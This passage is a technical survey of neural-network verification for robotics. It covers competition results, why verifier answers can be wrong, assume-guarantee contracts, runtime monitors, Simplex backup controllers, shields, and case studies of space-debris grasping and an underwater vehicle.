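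The cart-and-pole benchmark uses the network 500 times, and at the end the position, the angle and the angle's rate of change must all lie within 0.001 of zero. CORA's proof shrinks each side of the starting set to 40% of its original length, which leaves 2.6% of the four-dimensional volume. In JuliaReach's partial result for the quadrotor, the six uncertain quantities vary by 0.004 instead of 0.4, so the proof covers a trillionth of the intended volume.

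### From 2019 to 2026

Three tools attempted five benchmarks in 2019, and each tool verified fewer than two on average, according to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. Four tools attempted seven benchmarks in 2020. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) describes four tools, including newcomers CORA and POLAR, and ten benchmarks. In 2023, three tools worked on ten benchmarks.

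The 2024 edition had five tools and 12 benchmarks. JuliaReach and NNV each ran up to ten times faster than the year before on versions of TORA, but three older benchmarks had new specifications, so not all times were comparable. The benchmark set has not changed since. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) again lists five tools, with immrax replacing GoTube. NNV did not take part in 2026, which left four tools.

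Because the problems and the server stayed the same, the last three years give a clean record of each tool's speed, in seconds:

| Tool and instance | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, quadrotor | 215 | 30 | 33 |
| CORA, navigation (robust) | 13.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| JuliaReach, TORA (ReLU) | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| JuliaReach, double pendulum | 1,520 | about 2,400 | 825 |
| JuliaReach, unicycle | 37 | 16 | 7 |

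CORA's sevenfold gain on the quadrotor may be partly due to tuning, since its developers adjusted the settings for every benchmark in 2025. Changes to the Julia compiler had slowed JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries, and the tool's gains in 2026 followed a rewrite of those libraries. On TORA and the double pendulum, part of the improvement just reversed a slowdown in 2025. Compared with 2024, JuliaReach is 2.8 times as fast on TORA and 1.8 times as fast on the double pendulum.

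Greater speed has not led to any more instances being decided. CROWN-Reach had already decided the same 21 instances in 2024, and no sound tool has decided the other two.

In 2024 GoTube, the statistical tool, verified the full cart-and-pole problem in 40 seconds and the quadrotor in 8. Its guarantee holds with 90% confidence, so one or two of its 16 positive results could be wrong without contradicting that guarantee. Sound tools have proved all 16 except the cart and pole, including docking from the smaller starting set that GoTube used. This is good evidence that GoTube is accurate on these problems, but a 10% chance of error would be far too high for an aircraft.

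### How well the benchmarks represent real robots

The quadrotor benchmark has twelve states, which are enough to describe the position, orientation and motion of a rigid drone, and it uses a plausible mass and normal gravity. The docking benchmark uses a standard approximation of motion in orbit. These benchmarks are a reasonable starting point for low-level controllers of such machines.

The airplane model is much less realistic. Its mass and gravity are both set to 1, and the network directly sets the forces and turning moments along all three axes. The model has no separate equations for airflow over the wings, which is much of what makes a real airplane hard to control.

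Every controller in the set also receives exact measurements. Only the unicycle has a disturbance, of at most 0.0001. None of the plants touches anything, so the benchmarks don't test walking or gripping, where contact changes the motion abruptly. In 2024 the organisers planned to add plants that switch between different equations of motion, but the 2026 set contains the same 12 problems. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a tool can handle a complete robot. Failure is more informative, because a tool that cannot analyse a four-state cart over ten seconds is unlikely to handle a larger machine that updates its commands as often.

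### Why so few tools enter

VNN-COMP attracted 13 tools in 2026, more than three times as many as AINNCS. One likely reason for the gap is that AINNCS lacks a common file format. The organisers share the plants as program code, such as MATLAB functions, and the properties as plain text, so each team has to translate them by hand. Sasaki and colleagues hope that a standard for closed loops, similar to VNN-LIB, would make it easier for new teams to enter.

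Neural networks are probably not the main obstacle to participation. The category for linear systems involves no neural networks, yet Holzinger and Ladner list only two tools in it, CORA and JuliaReach, both of which also compete in AINNCS. Reachability tools take years to build, and few groups maintain one. Eight tools took part in AINNCS between 2020 and 2023, and most have since stopped entering. NNV was absent, but its developers still appear to be working on it, since it came fifth in VNN-COMP the same summer.

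The small number of competing tools also limits cross-checking. At least two tools agree on each of the 21 settled instances, but without CROWN-Reach, seven of those verdicts would come from only one tool.

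## Whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs even if its method is sound. When it reports a counterexample, anyone can check the claim by running the network on that input. But no number of test runs can confirm the answer "proved", because it covers infinitely many inputs.

VNN-COMP relies on disagreement between tools to detect false proofs. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers check the counterexample and count the proof as wrong if the counterexample is valid. A false proof goes unnoticed when no tool finds a counterexample.

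*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Marabou reported proofs for the entire vision transformer benchmark in 2023, while no tool found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. This is a good reason to wait for an independent check before relying on ACT's 200 transformer proofs from 2026.

### Wrong answers in 2026

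Ladner and colleagues count "incorrect results (or missing CE [counterexample])". Their results for each benchmark show where these errors occurred in the regular track.

| Tool | Errors | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP 661, sixteen others 294 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU 14 |
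| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN 2 |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench 1 |

The other five tools had none. NeuralSAT still finished fourth because its errors cost it only its scores on two benchmarks.

The count combines invalid counterexamples and false proofs. A user can discover an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof could let an unsafe network into service. The published tables do not separate the two errors, though they contain some clues.

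Agate's errors were probably mostly invalid counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, reports a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output. This fits the results, since the organisers accepted 254 of Agate's proofs and none of its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's one error was probably also an invalid counterexample. Only a valid counterexample can overrule a proof, and no other tool answered that instance.

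ACT's seven errors on the distribution-shift benchmark are more worrying. All seven occurred on instances for which other tools found valid counterexamples, so some or all of them may be false proofs. That would also give readers less reason to trust ACT's transformer results.

In the competition's results, "unsat" means only that nobody refuted a tool's claim that no violation exists. Some of the answers credited as proofs were never intended to be proofs. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for its highest and lowest outputs, and answers "unsat" if the range it finds contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox received credit for 204 of them. On the cGAN benchmark, it was credited with nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

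### Hidden counterexamples

The best way to catch false proofs is to use problems with known answers. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench by training networks to contain specific counterexamples. They take an input, choose a random point within the allowed range around it, and train the network to misclassify that point. The rest of the training is adversarial, in which a gradient attack searches for other errors and the network learns to correct them.

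These two aims conflict, and Zhou and colleagues needed two techniques to reconcile them. They kept the wrong class's score at the planted point only slightly above the correct class's, because a larger margin made the point easier for attacks to find. They also retrained on attacks from several recent rounds, because retraining on only the newest ones tended to undo earlier fixes. Finally, they ran a stronger attack and discarded every instance in which it found a counterexample or the planted point was not one.

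The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Half of the original inputs had no planted counterexample, so developers could not assume that every property was false. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN's developers helped build the benchmark, which is more credible for having exposed bugs in their own tool.

In the competition's 2026 version, five tools each proved 14 properties, and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to all but one of the other 46. SuperSimple's ordinary gradient attack found none, so the counterexamples are hard to find with simple searches. NeuralSAT's eight errors were all on instances outside the 14 that hold. CORA made no errors, but it found no counterexamples and left 46 instances undecided. Its lack of errors is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks, because a tool that runs out of time cannot report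 a false proof.

### Logic puzzles with known answers

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark takes its answers from logical formulas. Each instance begins as a random formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all the clauses. Manino generated 50 formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot, with 2 to 100 variables each.

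He then turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer, in which 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The clause above fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and a single neuron can detect this:

ReLU(c − a − b)

This equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 for every other combination of true and false. The network's first output reaches 1 only when all the clauses hold. Its second output excludes values between 0 and 1. An expression such as ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) would work for this, because it is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so a counterexample exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

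SuperSimple's 14 errors are all on formulas that can be satisfied. Rounding may have contributed. The second output is exactly zero at a valid counterexample and positive for nearby inputs, so a tiny rounding error could make a real counterexample look impossible.

SAT ReLU is a weaker test of proofs than SoundnessBench because its counterexamples are easy to find. α,β-CROWN typically found one in about 0.2 seconds. A tool that searches for counterexamples before it attempts a proof may therefore never run the code that could produce a false proof.

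Developers can also find bugs in a verifier without knowing the correct answer to a verification problem. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside it lie within the bounds ACT has computed. If a neuron's computed upper bound is 1.5 and a sample gives 2, the bound is wrong. This check can catch bugs that have not yet led to a wrong answer, but only if a sample produces a value outside a faulty bound.

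### Real numbers and rounded ones

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the network as it runs, because most proofs ignore rounding. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps about seven significant digits. An extreme example shows the effect:

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

For x between 0 and 1, y equals x in exact arithmetic. But single-precision numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x away and returns 0. A verifier could correctly prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is, and the running network would violate this property for every such x.

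Trained networks rarely have such weights, so rounding errors are usually much smaller and matter only when an output is very close to its limit. The order of operations also affects the result. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Libraries and processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network file can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

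The verifier's calculations are rounded too, so an upper bound that should be slightly above a limit may come out slightly below it, creating a false proof. Rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down prevents this, but it loosens the bounds and takes extra work.

PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness without restriction in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, but in 2026, when PyRAT ran on a GPU machine, they limited the claim to CPUs. Some of its 2026 proofs may therefore lack the guarantee that its 2025 proofs had.

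### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to miss the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so a checker could accept a counterexample to a property that holds. For example, the network y = ReLU(10x), with x between 0 and 1, has a maximum output of 10. If a counterexample must have y ≥ 10.00005, none exists. But a checker that allows errors of 0.0001 would accept x = 1.0001, which gives y = 10.001. One tool could then get credit for proving the property and another for finding a counterexample to it.

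The organisers changed the procedure in 2026:

1. They check the input against the original specification, with no tolerance.
2. They run the network on that input in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, with fixed versions of the supporting software, and ignore any output that the tool reported.
3. If the resulting output meets the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any claimed proof.
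4. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but its counterexample does not overrule a proof.
5. Otherwise the answer is incorrect.

In the example, the checker now rejects x = 1.0001 at the first step. The input x = 1 gives an output of 10, which misses by 0.00005 and falls under the fourth step.

The fourth step still allows contradictory answers to earn points, and this seems to have happened. On the nonlinear cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, covering all 50 instances. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. At least one instance was therefore counted as both proved and refuted, and no tool was penalised.

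This is a reasonable way to run a competition, since it does not penalize tools for tiny numerical differences. The fixed environment gives less assurance about a robot. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, and that borderline cases may come out differently in other environments. An engineer would do better to prove a slightly stricter property, with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

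### Proofs that another program can check

Proof production addresses bugs in the verifier more directly. The verifier records why the property holds, and a much smaller program, the checker, repeats the reasoning. Users then have to trust the checker instead of the verifier.

In the branch-and-bound example from the section on single networks, the task was to prove that the output y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Such a record for this proof could list the three cases and, for each case, the inequalities to add up and the multiplier for each inequality.

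| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, half of x₁ ≤ 1, half of −x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Both neurons on | y ≤ 2x₁, twice x₁ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| First on, second off | y ≤ x₁ + x₂, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that each inequality follows from the network or the input limits, and that the sums are right. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers. If a bug had changed the second "half" in the first row to 0.4, x₂ would not cancel out, and the checker would reject that step. A checker can also use exact fractions to catch the verifier's rounding errors. But the proof would still describe the network as computed in exact arithmetic, not the rounded version that a computer runs.

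Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, because the checker doesn't have to search for good slopes or choose which neuron to split. But the record of the proof can become very large. If each case needed 1,000 multipliers of 8 bytes, a proof with a million cases would take 8 gigabytes. A verifier that keeps no record can discard each case as soon as it has dealt with it.

Isac and colleagues published a method for producing proofs in Marabou in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published on generating and checking proofs. Zhou and colleagues object that such a method works only for the verifier it was built for and cannot test independently developed tools. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers a longer-term goal, but do not estimate how much time or storage they would take. Until proofs are mandatory, the competition will keep depending on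 other tools to find mistakes.

### The network that runs on the robot

Even a checked proof applies only to the network file that the verifier read, and engineers often change a network before they install it. Many small computers run quantised networks, which store each weight in a compact form such as an 8-bit integer. If 255 steps cover the range from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.008 wide, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.004. In a neuron with 20 inputs of up to 1 each, these changes can shift the weighted sum by up to 0.08, which is 800 times the competition's tolerance, and later layers can amplify the error.

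Rounding makes a quantised network's output jump, so the obvious solution of verifying that network itself is difficult for methods built around smooth or piecewise linear functions. The traffic-sign networks are an extreme case, with weights mostly restricted to −1 and 1, and no tool proved any of their properties in 2026.

Another option is to prove that the two networks' outputs stay close. If the original's output never exceeds 2.4 and the quantised version's never differs from it by more than 0.05, the quantised output never exceeds 2.45. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such a comparison. The 2026 competition included a benchmark named "isomorphic ACAS Xu", which, judging by its name, compares aircraft networks that have the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN decided all 50 instances, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for four. These networks are small, so the result is only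 modest evidence that the approach would work for a network that processes camera images.

A verifier can also treat the weights as uncertain, as the latest version of NNV does. A proof that holds whenever every weight is within 0.004 of its original value would also cover the rounded weights. It would not cover the rounding of values passed between layers, which must be accounted for separately.

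After verification, someone may quantise the network, retrain it, convert it to another format or resize the camera images differently. Storing a fingerprint of the verified file, as Vehicle does, detects a replaced network but not a change in the software that prepares its inputs.

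## Verifying the whole robot: contracts, model checking and runtime monitors

A proof about a neural network covers only one component of a robot. Other software prepares the network's inputs and acts on its outputs, so a claim about the whole robot needs evidence for every component and an argument that the components fit together.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract states the conditions a component relies on and the properties it guarantees when those conditions hold. In *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) write such contracts for the four components of a planetary rover and choose suitable verification methods for each.

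| Component | Task | Testing | Simulation | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Interprets camera images | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | Proposes routes to the next inspection point | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan-reasoning agent | Chooses a route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware interface | Sends commands to the motors | Yes | Yes | No |

Each contract has the form A(i) → ◇G(o), meaning that if the assumption A holds for the input i, the guarantee G eventually holds for the output o. For example, the agent assumes that every plan it receives contains the goal, and guarantees that it will choose a plan shorter than all the others.

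Even this small contract has gaps. If two plans tie for shortest, no choice satisfies the guarantee. If the planner finds no route, the assumption that every plan includes the goal is trivially true, but the agent has no plan to choose.

Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give a rule for joining two components. It has four conditions:

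1. If A₁ holds, the first component eventually delivers G₁.
2. If A₂ holds, the second component eventually delivers G₂.
3. The first component's output is the second component's input.
4. G₁ implies A₂.

Therefore, if A₁ holds, G₂ eventually holds. In their example, a detector passes obstacles to a planner, which passes routes to an agent. Applying the rule twice shows that, given valid camera input, the agent eventually returns the shortest path. They proved the planner's contract in the modelling language Event-B and the agent's in the agent programming language Gwendolen. They left the detector to testing because it may contain a learned component.

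The fourth condition exposes mismatches between components. Suppose the detector guarantees obstacle positions to within 0.5 metres, but the planner assumes they are accurate to within 0.3. Both components may meet their own contracts, and the rover can still hit a rock. The planner also needs a guarantee that the detector reports every real obstacle. A guarantee that every reported obstacle is real is not enough, because a detector that reports nothing would satisfy it. Perception contracts address the same problem for a network's estimation errors.

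The rule has limits. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a detector that reports a rock after the rover has hit it still satisfies the contract. The rule also describes a chain, but a robot works in a loop, where each movement changes the next camera image. One solution is to prove that each step preserves the guarantee if all earlier steps did, as in the crosswind example.

The components' contracts may also be too weak to prove the property that matters. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) uses a rover's contracts to derive that the rover recharges fully when required, but not that it never runs out of battery. An earlier method proved the stronger property by stating it at the start and showing that the contracts implied it.

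### Methods for the parts that are not learned

Engineers can apply older formal methods to the ordinary software around a network.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A model of the decision logic and a temporal property | Confirmation that every run satisfies the property, or a run that violates it |
| Hybrid-systems theorem proving (KeYmaera X) | A control program, equations of motion and a safety claim | A machine-checked proof, or the steps that remain unproved |
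| Program verification (Dafny) | A program annotated with conditions on its inputs, outputs and loops | Confirmation, or the conditions that the tool could not prove |
| RoboChart | Diagrams of the software's states and transitions | A formal model for checking properties and generating simulations and tests |

Model checking suits decision logic because such logic often has few states. A rover with three modes, ten battery levels and 100 map squares has 3,000 combinations, which a model checker can examine one by one. Two such rovers together have nine million, and this rapid growth is the method's main weakness.

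A theorem prover can treat quantities as symbols instead of trying individual values. The barrier example used a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but KeYmaera X can prove for any braking rate b that a car moving at speed v stops within distance d if v² ≤ 2bd. For harder problems, a person usually has to supply the key condition that stays true throughout the motion.

Dafny needs similar help with loops. To prove that a program finds the smallest number in a list, the programmer states that, after each pass through the loop, the stored number is the smallest seen so far. Dafny turns the program and its conditions into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver.

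RoboChart is useful when a team wants several kinds of evidence from one model. In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that finds a fire on a building's wall and sprays it. Its developers modelled the software in RoboChart and used a companion language, RoboSim, to help generate simulations. They also generated tests from a model and compared the drone's behaviour with the model's predictions.

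These methods often apply to a model of the software instead of the code itself. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes a simulated Mars rover whose components were written in C++ or Python. The researchers considered proofs about this code infeasible, so they monitored the running software instead.

### Monitors generated from requirements

A runtime monitor checks a property only on the run that is actually happening, so it needs far less computation than a proof about all runs. ROSMonitoring generates monitors for ROS (Robot Operating System), the standard software for passing messages between a robot's components. It works as follows:

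1. An engineer writes a requirement in FRET, which produces a temporal-logic formula.
2. The engineer lists the message channels to watch, and ROSMonitoring generates a monitor that intercepts them.
3. The monitor passes each message to a separate program, the oracle, which checks it against the formula.
4. If a message violates the formula, the monitor publishes a warning that other software can act on.

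A runtime monitor can check the rule that a gripper may close only near the chosen grasping point, written "always (grasp → near)". While the gripper stays open, the verdict is "satisfied so far". If it closes in the wrong place, the verdict permanently becomes "violated". The verdict can become "satisfied" only when the run ends, because until then the next message might break the rule.

Copilot is another framework for generating monitors. Engineers have used it to turn FRET requirements into monitors written in a restricted subset of C, and have built those monitors into ICAROUS, software for autonomous unmanned aircraft.

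A monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent harm. In a simulation described in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021), a monitor reports an error if a robot's battery falls below 30% before the robot reaches the charger. This warning is useful because the robot still has charge left. A monitor for "the battery is never empty" would report the violation when the robot could no longer act.

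### Simplex: a verified controller in reserve

The Simplex pattern adds a backup controller to runtime monitoring. A learned controller drives the machine, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified backup before the machine reaches a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe.

Suppose a learned controller drives the car from the barrier example towards the wall at 20 metres per second and can accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared. The backup controller brakes as before and needs 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks only every half second, the car could travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes another 44.1 metres, so the module must switch if the wall is less than 54.35 metres away. If the distance sensor can be wrong by a metre, the module must switch at any reading below 55.35 metres.

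This calculation depends on the brakes. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it would need almost 84 metres, and the backup would take over too late.

The pattern also needs a safe state the machine can reach. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might be a holding pattern. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes a ground experiment in which a backup controller kept a spacecraft simulator within a line-of-sight limit. The guarantee depends on the model of the motion, the actuator limits, a verified set of states from which the backup works, and a bound on disturbances. According to the survey, an estimator's usual measure of uncertainty does not provide that bound, because it describes the typical spread of errors, not the largest possible error.

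This arrangement can fail if a sensor gives wrong readings. When shiny walls made the racing car's laser scanner register open space, those readings would not have caused a decision module using the same scanner to switch. Adding a different kind of sensor would help, provided that the same conditions did not cause errors in both.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. To build the shield, a tool uses a simplified model of the environment to compute the set of states from which the agent can keep obeying a safety rule forever. The shield blocks any action that could take the agent out of this set.

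A cleaning robot, for example, might use one unit of charge per step, whether it moves or waits. It must never run out of charge away from its charger, so its state is safe if it has at least as many units as the number of moves to the charger. A robot with five units that is four moves away is therefore in a safe state.

| Proposed action | Charge left | Moves to charger | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
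| Move closer | 4 | 3 | Allows it |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | Allows it |
| Move away | 4 | 5 | Blocks it |

The shield can operate during both training and use. But an agent trained with a shield may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so removing the shield after training could be dangerous.

The shield also depends on an accurate model. If crossing a carpet uses two units of charge per move but the model assumes less, the robot could run out of charge even though the shield approved every step. Farrell and colleagues' workshop report lists producing correct and useful environment models as a current challenge for shields.

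### Safety filters for large learned models

Monitors, backup controllers and shields suit very large models because they check only the model's commands and the robot's state. The proof about the backup controller does not depend on the model's size.

A large model may be slow to compute a command. If it takes half a second while the robot approaches an object at 0.2 metres per second, the robot is 10 centimetres closer when the command arrives. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* therefore recommends checking the age of the observation used to compute each command, as well as the command's units and limits. The clearance between the robot and the object must cover errors in the estimated position, movement during sensing and computation, tracking errors and the braking distance. As the remaining margin shrinks, the supervising software must slow the robot or obtain another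 observation while recovery is still possible.

A related approach is to have the network produce a candidate movement and conventional software enforce the constraints. The survey describes an experiment with Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, in which a network generated an initial trajectory and an optimisation program then handled the motion and safety constraints. The network was small and specialised, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that the approach would work with a large general-purpose model.

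These filters also miss dangers that their rules do not describe. A filter that prevents collisions would not stop a household robot from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. This is a bigger problem for general-purpose robots, because nobody can list every task a user might request.

### Case study: grasping space debris

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) verifies a robot arm that a spacecraft would use to capture a spent rocket motor. A depth camera produces a point cloud, a set of points on the motor's surface. The software removes the background and stray points, divides the rest into smooth patches, computes a possible grasp for each patch and picks the best. It uses clustering and geometry, with no neural network.

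Verification began when the system was almost complete. The team wrote 20 requirements in FRET, proved five in Dafny and monitored eight, including one of the five. They checked three others only through the experimental set-up or by watching the robot. For example, they kept the motor still instead of checking that it was motionless, but they could not do this with debris tumbling in orbit. The remaining five are broader or more detailed versions of monitored requirements.

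Dafny completed all the proofs automatically, but they apply to a model, not to the Python code that the robot runs. The Python code uses library functions that Dafny lacks, so the team wrote simplified replacements. One of these removes points beyond a certain depth. To prove that its output is never empty, the team made it return the original point cloud whenever the filter would remove every point. This satisfies the requirement, but it passes on the points that the filter was meant to remove. The proof applies to the robot only if the Python filter also returns the original cloud in that case.

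Some of the formulas are weaker than the sentences they translate. The requirement to "generate several candidate grasping points" became

length(grasps) ≥ 0

which is true even of an empty list. The formulas also have no units. One gives an offset in centimetres and another gives a pulling distance in metres. The paper itself gives the pulling range in metres in its list of requirements and in centimetres in its discussion.

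The team tested the system in simulation and then on two robot arms, one acting as the spacecraft and the other holding the motor. The simulation met every monitored requirement, but the hardware initially violated two. The arm's safety mode prevented it from pulling the motor the required 0.3 to 0.5 metres, so the team lowered the minimum to 0.2. The gripper could not always apply the required 180 newtons, its maximum force, so the team changed the requirement to between 100 and 180 newtons, based on experiments.

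Weakening a requirement to suit the hardware is reasonable if the weaker version is still enough for the task. The new force range is good evidence about this gripper and this model of a motor, but it does not show that 100 newtons would hold real debris in orbit.

The team also injected one fault by reducing the grip force to 40 newtons. The motor slipped out while the arm was pulling, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations about 134 seconds after the system first detected the grasp. This test is weak evidence of how many faults the monitors would catch in practice, because it used only one fault, which was chosen to break a monitored requirement.

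The monitors read log files after the run, so they could not have prevented the slip. A live monitor might not have prevented it either, because the log shows the motor slipping from the gripper right after the low force reading.

### Case study: an underwater vehicle

The American defence research agency DARPA (2020) describes its Assured Autonomy programme as an effort to assure systems with learned components continually, during design and in operation. The programme's underwater test problem is the pipe-following vehicle from the first section, which must also avoid obstacles, without GPS and in currents that push it off course. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* describes a version of the vehicle that uses a learned component to adapt to faults and a monitor to check that component.

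Researchers studied the local robustness of the vehicle's sonar segmentation networks. *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks using relaxed reachability* extends methods for image classifiers to segmentation, which few tools can handle. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) notes that most verifiers were designed for classification and that sonar has its own kinds of uncertainty.

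Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study: Safety Verification of an Unmanned Underwater Vehicle*, used star sets to analyse whether a neural controller in closed loop with the vehicle keeps it from hitting a stationary object.

Such an analysis depends on assumptions about the starting state and the vehicle's motion, which monitors can check during a mission. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) tests this idea on a simulated vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. One monitored assumption is that the vehicle's position and heading lie in the region where verification succeeded. The method combines the confidence of several monitors into one figure. If one assumption holds with probability 0.9 and another with 0.95, both hold with probability between 0.85 and 0.9, depending on how their failures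 are related.

The vehicle's developers also used online reachability, which recomputes the reachable set during the mission using current information about the environment. Suppose the vehicle is 14 metres from the pipe and a current could push it closer by 0.2 metres per second despite its controller. It could be only 8 metres away after 30 seconds, so it should move out. If new measurements show that the drift is at most 0.1 metres per second, it will stay at least 11 metres away over the same period and can continue. An analysis before the mission would have to allow for the strongest current the vehicle might meet. Online analysis can be less cautious, but it must finish in time, and the measured limit must be correct.

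The developers organised the hazards in bow-tie diagrams, which show a hazard's possible causes, its consequences, and the barriers against both. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains how a tool named ReSonAte uses such a diagram to estimate risk while a road vehicle is driving. It looks up how often each threat occurs in the current conditions and how likely each barrier is to work, then calculates a hazard rate λ. The probability that the hazard occurs within time t is

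1 − e^(−λt)

If a threat occurs 0.02 times per minute and the barrier stops it 90% of the time, λ is 0.002 per minute and the risk over an hour is about 11%. If poor visibility reduces the barrier's success rate to 50%, the risk rises to 45%. These estimates are no more reliable than the data used to calculate the barrier's success rate.

Farrell and colleagues' workshop report lists the analyses of the underwater vehicle but not their results, and the paper it cites for the case is about small unmanned aircraft. The case is therefore good evidence that researchers can apply many of these methods to one type of vehicle, but weak evidence of how much safer the vehicle became.

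### Combining evidence of different strengths

The four-component rover has proofs for some components and only tests for others. Farrell and colleagues (2019) add up the methods applied to each component, get 9 out of a possible 12, and report this as 75% confidence. They present the score as a first attempt.

The score gives a test as much weight as a proof. The stated justification is that a proof usually covers an abstraction, while tests can run the real code. But the score also doesn't account for dependencies between components. If nobody had tested the vision system, the score would fall only to 67%, even though the planner's guarantee depends on the vision system's output.

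Probabilities are more meaningful but can give discouraging results. Suppose the vision system makes no mistakes on 1,000 independent test images. We can then be 95% confident that its error rate on similar images is below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a trip with 500 independent images would have a 78% chance of at least one error. Even perfect proofs for the planner and agent would not help when the vision system makes an error, because the proofs' assumptions would then be false.

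Another approach is to use formal verification, simulation and physical experiments to correct one another. The workshop report describes how researchers did this for a robot that hands a person table legs during assembly. They studied the handover with all three methods and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements of the others. This can reveal mistakes in any of the three, but it does not produce a single measure of confidence.

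In their report, Farrell and colleagues treat combining such results into one defensible assurance argument as an open question, and they ask whether different methods are even verifying the same property. In the debris case, the team both proved and monitored the requirement that the filtered point cloud be non-empty and no larger than the original. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) confirms that the proofs and monitors were based on the same FRET requirements. But the proof covers every allowed input to a simplified model, while the monitor covers the real program only on the recorded runs, so both could miss a bug in the Python code that affects only unusual point clouds.

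## Usability for robotics engineers and teaching

Verification specialists produced almost all the results described so far. An engineer who has just trained a controller faces more basic problems, such as which tool will accept the network and what to do when the tool returns "unknown".

### From a trained network to an answer

Suppose an engineer has used PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, to train a network that steers a small delivery robot. The robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. To check this with a verifier, the engineer has to export the network, write the property, model the robot, choose a tool and interpret its output.

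PyTorch can export the network to an ONNX file with a few lines of code. The engineer should then run both versions on the same few hundred inputs, because some layers behave differently in training and in use, so exporting in the wrong mode produces a different function. A particular verifier may still be unable to use a correct file. König found that only one of his five CPU-based tools accepted networks with max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image. That tool solved 5 of 500 queries. Another tool, Neurify, left many queries about handwritten digits unsolved, mostly because it accepts images with two or four dimensions and the networks expected three.

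The easiest solution is to plan for verification before training. Nearly every tool supports fully connected layers with ReLU neurons, and replacing an unsupported layer later usually means retraining the network.

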